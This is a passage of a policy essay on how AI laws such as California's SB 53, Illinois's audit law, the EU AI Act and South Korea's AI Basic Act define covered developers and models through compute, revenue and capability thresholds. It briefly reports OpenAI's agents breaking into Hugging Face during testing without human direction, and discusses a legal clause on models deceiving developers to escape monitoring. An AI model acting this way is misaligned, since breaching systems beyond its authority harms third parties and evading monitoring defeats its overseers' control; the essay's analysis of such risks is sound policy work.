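SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. The Act's stated purposes include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

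Illinois used the same two tests when it became the first state to require independent safety audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. A revenue test suits this duty well because an audit is expensive and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford one.

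Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made a broader case for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that the risks come from a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its research and how it uses models before releasing them. A rule for one finished model can miss these activities, and changes in how developers build models can soon make its threshold obsolete. Governments already supervise banks as institutions, instead of relying only on rules for each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested using spending on AI research and development to determine which companies to regulate.

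The attack on Hugging Face supports them on one point. It happened inside OpenAI's testing programme, where the company's general security practices mattered at least as much as any particular model's features. A duty to secure test environments would make sense for a company like OpenAI whatever model it was testing.

Spending is also a better measure than revenue, because a company's sales are a poor guide to what it can build. In 2025 investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, though it had no product on the market. A revenue test could miss such a company for years. Because the test uses the previous year's sales, it could then take another year to cover the company after its revenue passed the threshold.

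Suppose a start-up has $3 billion from investors, $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that is excellent at breaking into computer networks. The middle column of the table shows its duties under SB 53. If it had trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the last column would apply.

| Duty under SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and over $500 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, lower revenue | Never over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
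|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for new models | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about new models, such as their intended uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |

The start-up would have to publish the languages its hacking model supports, but not how it assessed the chance of a catastrophe. It would also be exempt from the Illinois audit. California's legislators knew about this gap, and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting to regulate smaller companies is reasonable if they usually stay well behind large ones, but distillation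 and open-weight models make it riskier.

Size tests can also cover companies that nobody had in mind. Airbnb easily passes $500 million in revenue, though hardly any of it comes from developing AI. Curl suggests limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and leave out Airbnb. That seems sensible, but "substantial" would need its own threshold, such as a minimum amount spent on training models.

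### Verbs instead of nouns

The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argued in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI. The technology takes too many forms and changes too quickly, so even a careful definition soon covers too much, too little or the wrong things. They criticised a California law on social media bots for defining "bot" so broadly that it could include people using smartphones. American vehicle safety standards were too narrow because they assumed that every driver was human, which could keep safer machine drivers off the road.

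Casey and Lemley advised lawmakers to regulate behaviour rather than types of thing wherever possible. If a law has to distinguish robots from other things, they would rather have courts decide case by case than have a legislature define robots in advance. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want a temporary one written by regulators, who can change it more easily than legislators can.

American law on ticket touts shows how a rule about behaviour works. Touts used software to buy concert tickets faster than fans could. Congress responded with the BOTS Act of 2016, which forbids getting round the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. Despite the Act's name, nobody has to prove that a bot was involved. A tout who gets round the limits with a language model, a simple script or a group of people breaks the same rule, so Congress won't have to amend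 it when the software changes.

Adams and colleagues make a similar case in the handbook's closing chapter, "When Not to Define AI". Discrimination, deception and unsafe products all existed before AI, and a law against them can apply regardless of the tool. They also report that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill about automated systems that make important decisions, needed no new wording after ChatGPT appeared, while drafters had to revise several definitions of AI. This is some evidence that such wording lasts, but the bill never became law, so no court has applied it and no company has had a reason to look for gaps in it.

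Regulating conduct works least well when waiting for someone to misbehave would be too late. If a landlord uses software that rejects Black tenants, a court can order compensation and make him stop. If a model helps someone to release a new virus, punishing that person afterwards won't undo the deaths. The threat of paying compensation also doesn't always make a developer careful enough. A company worth $50 million loses no more by causing $5 billion of damage than by causing $50 million, because it goes bankrupt either way.

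It can also be unclear whose behaviour counts. American computer-crime law generally punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but by the company's account no human directed them to, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove that anyone intended it. SB 53 addresses this problem by defining catastrophic risk to include things a model might do without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording lets drafters refer to existing crimes without deciding whether a machine can intend anything.

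Even so, the definition sets a very high threshold of harm. A catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face attack. Whether California law requires OpenAI to report the attack could therefore depend on a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

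Rules about behaviour can do without a definition of AI only when the forbidden act is bad whoever does it and with whatever tool. Most preventive duties are burdensome, so they have to specify who bears them. Casey and Lemley's defenders could say that lawmakers can regulate earlier behaviour, just as speed limits apply before anyone crashes. "Do not release a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities" is such a rule, but without a definition it would apply to a student's homework as well as to Astra. To exempt the student, the drafter needs a threshold based on compute, spending, capability or something similar.

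### Rules without definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Many governments have issued rules and guidance on general-purpose AI without defining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 documents, including laws, official guidance and draft bills, from the EU and 19 countries that host no leading AI developer, such as Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Of these, 59 contained provisions on general-purpose AI but did not define it or a subclass such as generative AI. Definitions were even rarer in binding law, where 15 of 20 documents had none. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments define the technology most precisely in guidance and strategy papers, where precision matters least.

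Seventeen of the jurisdictions had at least one definition. Of these, 15 cover a system if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content, such as images or text. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical threshold and let officials designate particular systems.

Some laws work without defining AI. A law that bans sexual images of children can apply to AI-generated images without saying what kind of model made them, an approach Casey and Lemley would approve of. A missing definition is a bigger problem when a law requires models to be assessed or tested, because a company needs to know whether the duty falls on whoever trained the model or on whoever built a product with it. Schwab and colleagues found that many definitions leave this unclear, and that outside the EU no jurisdiction in the study legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

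They also found that prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". That is true of many such rules but not all, since an official can enforce a ban on a use as soon as someone starts using the system that way, before anyone is harmed. But the ban still doesn't apply to a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused.

The study is a working paper, and it leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It also counts documents and provisions, which can't show how well they work. It does show that governments commonly write rules without defining general-purpose AI, but it is much less clear whether they chose to do so for good reasons.

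### Combining the tests

Combining tests narrows a law if a developer or model must meet all of them, and broadens it if meeting any one is enough.

South Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, sets three criteria that a system must meet together. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, lists them as training compute of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Eichen also includes impact on life and safety in the third criterion. Developers of systems that meet all three must manage the systems' risks and report safety incidents to the government within 24 hours.

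The extra criteria can exempt a company whose huge model does something harmless. But they bring back the vagueness that the numerical threshold was meant to remove, because people can disagree about what is state of the art. The consequences of a wrong decision are small for now, since the government is generally not imposing fines during 2026 and Eichen puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000.

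The EU takes the broader approach. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equally serious. In the start-up's case, the Commission could act even if the hacking model had been trained with only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, provided it was a general-purpose model and the Commission knew about it. But the developer may not be able to tell in advance that the rules will apply.

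A broader test can easily go too far. If California covered every company that had either trained a frontier model or earned $500 million, large supermarket chains would have to publish AI safety frameworks. A more sensible version would cover developers above a compute threshold, plus any others whose models a regulator had good evidence to consider dangerous. A company's size could then determine how much paperwork it has to do, rather than whether anyone examines its model.

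### Keeping a threshold up to date

Since any number will age, many of these laws say who can change it or recommend a change.

| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | When needed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by decree | When needed |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Yearly advice, due from January 2027 |
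| Illinois's SB 315 | The legislature, after a report from the state's emergency agency | Yearly reports, due from January 2029 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency, with approval from a new board | Yearly |

SB 53 only lets California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definition, although Curl writes that the department can update it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations. Their caution is understandable, because whoever sets the threshold decides which companies have to obey the law. But if the threshold went out of date as quickly as the one for computer exports, the legislature would have to amend the Act six times in ten years. A yearly review may be too slow even when legislators follow the recommendations, since OpenAI's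 models went from High to Critical on the company's cybersecurity scale in seven months.

The instructions for the review matter as much as its timetable. SB 53 directs the department to keep "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As leading companies use more compute, that could mean raising the threshold, and a model as dangerous as today's would no longer be covered once better ones appeared. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should probably fall over time, because developers need less compute to reach that level. Legislators have to choose between these aims, because a review can't achieve both with a single threshold.

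In the United States, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. This makes it riskier to leave a federal definition vague and hope that an agency will fill it in. The decision still allows Congress to give an agency express authority to define a particular term, so Adams and colleagues overstate it when they say that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. A federal law could still let an agency update a compute threshold if Congress said so clearly and set limits on the agency's choice.

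The handbook's main advice is to choose a definition that suits the law's purpose. Adams and colleagues don't think there is one correct definition of AI. They found that drafters often copy wording from laws with different purposes, and they warn against it. A companion term, such as "developer" or "consequential decision", may also determine who is covered, so copying the definition of AI alone can change its effect.

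SB 53's thresholds were written for a transparency law, under which a company covered by mistake has to publish some documents. A law that used the same thresholds to ban dangerous models would ban models because they took a lot of computing power to train, and it would leave the start-up free to sell its hacking model, which took less.
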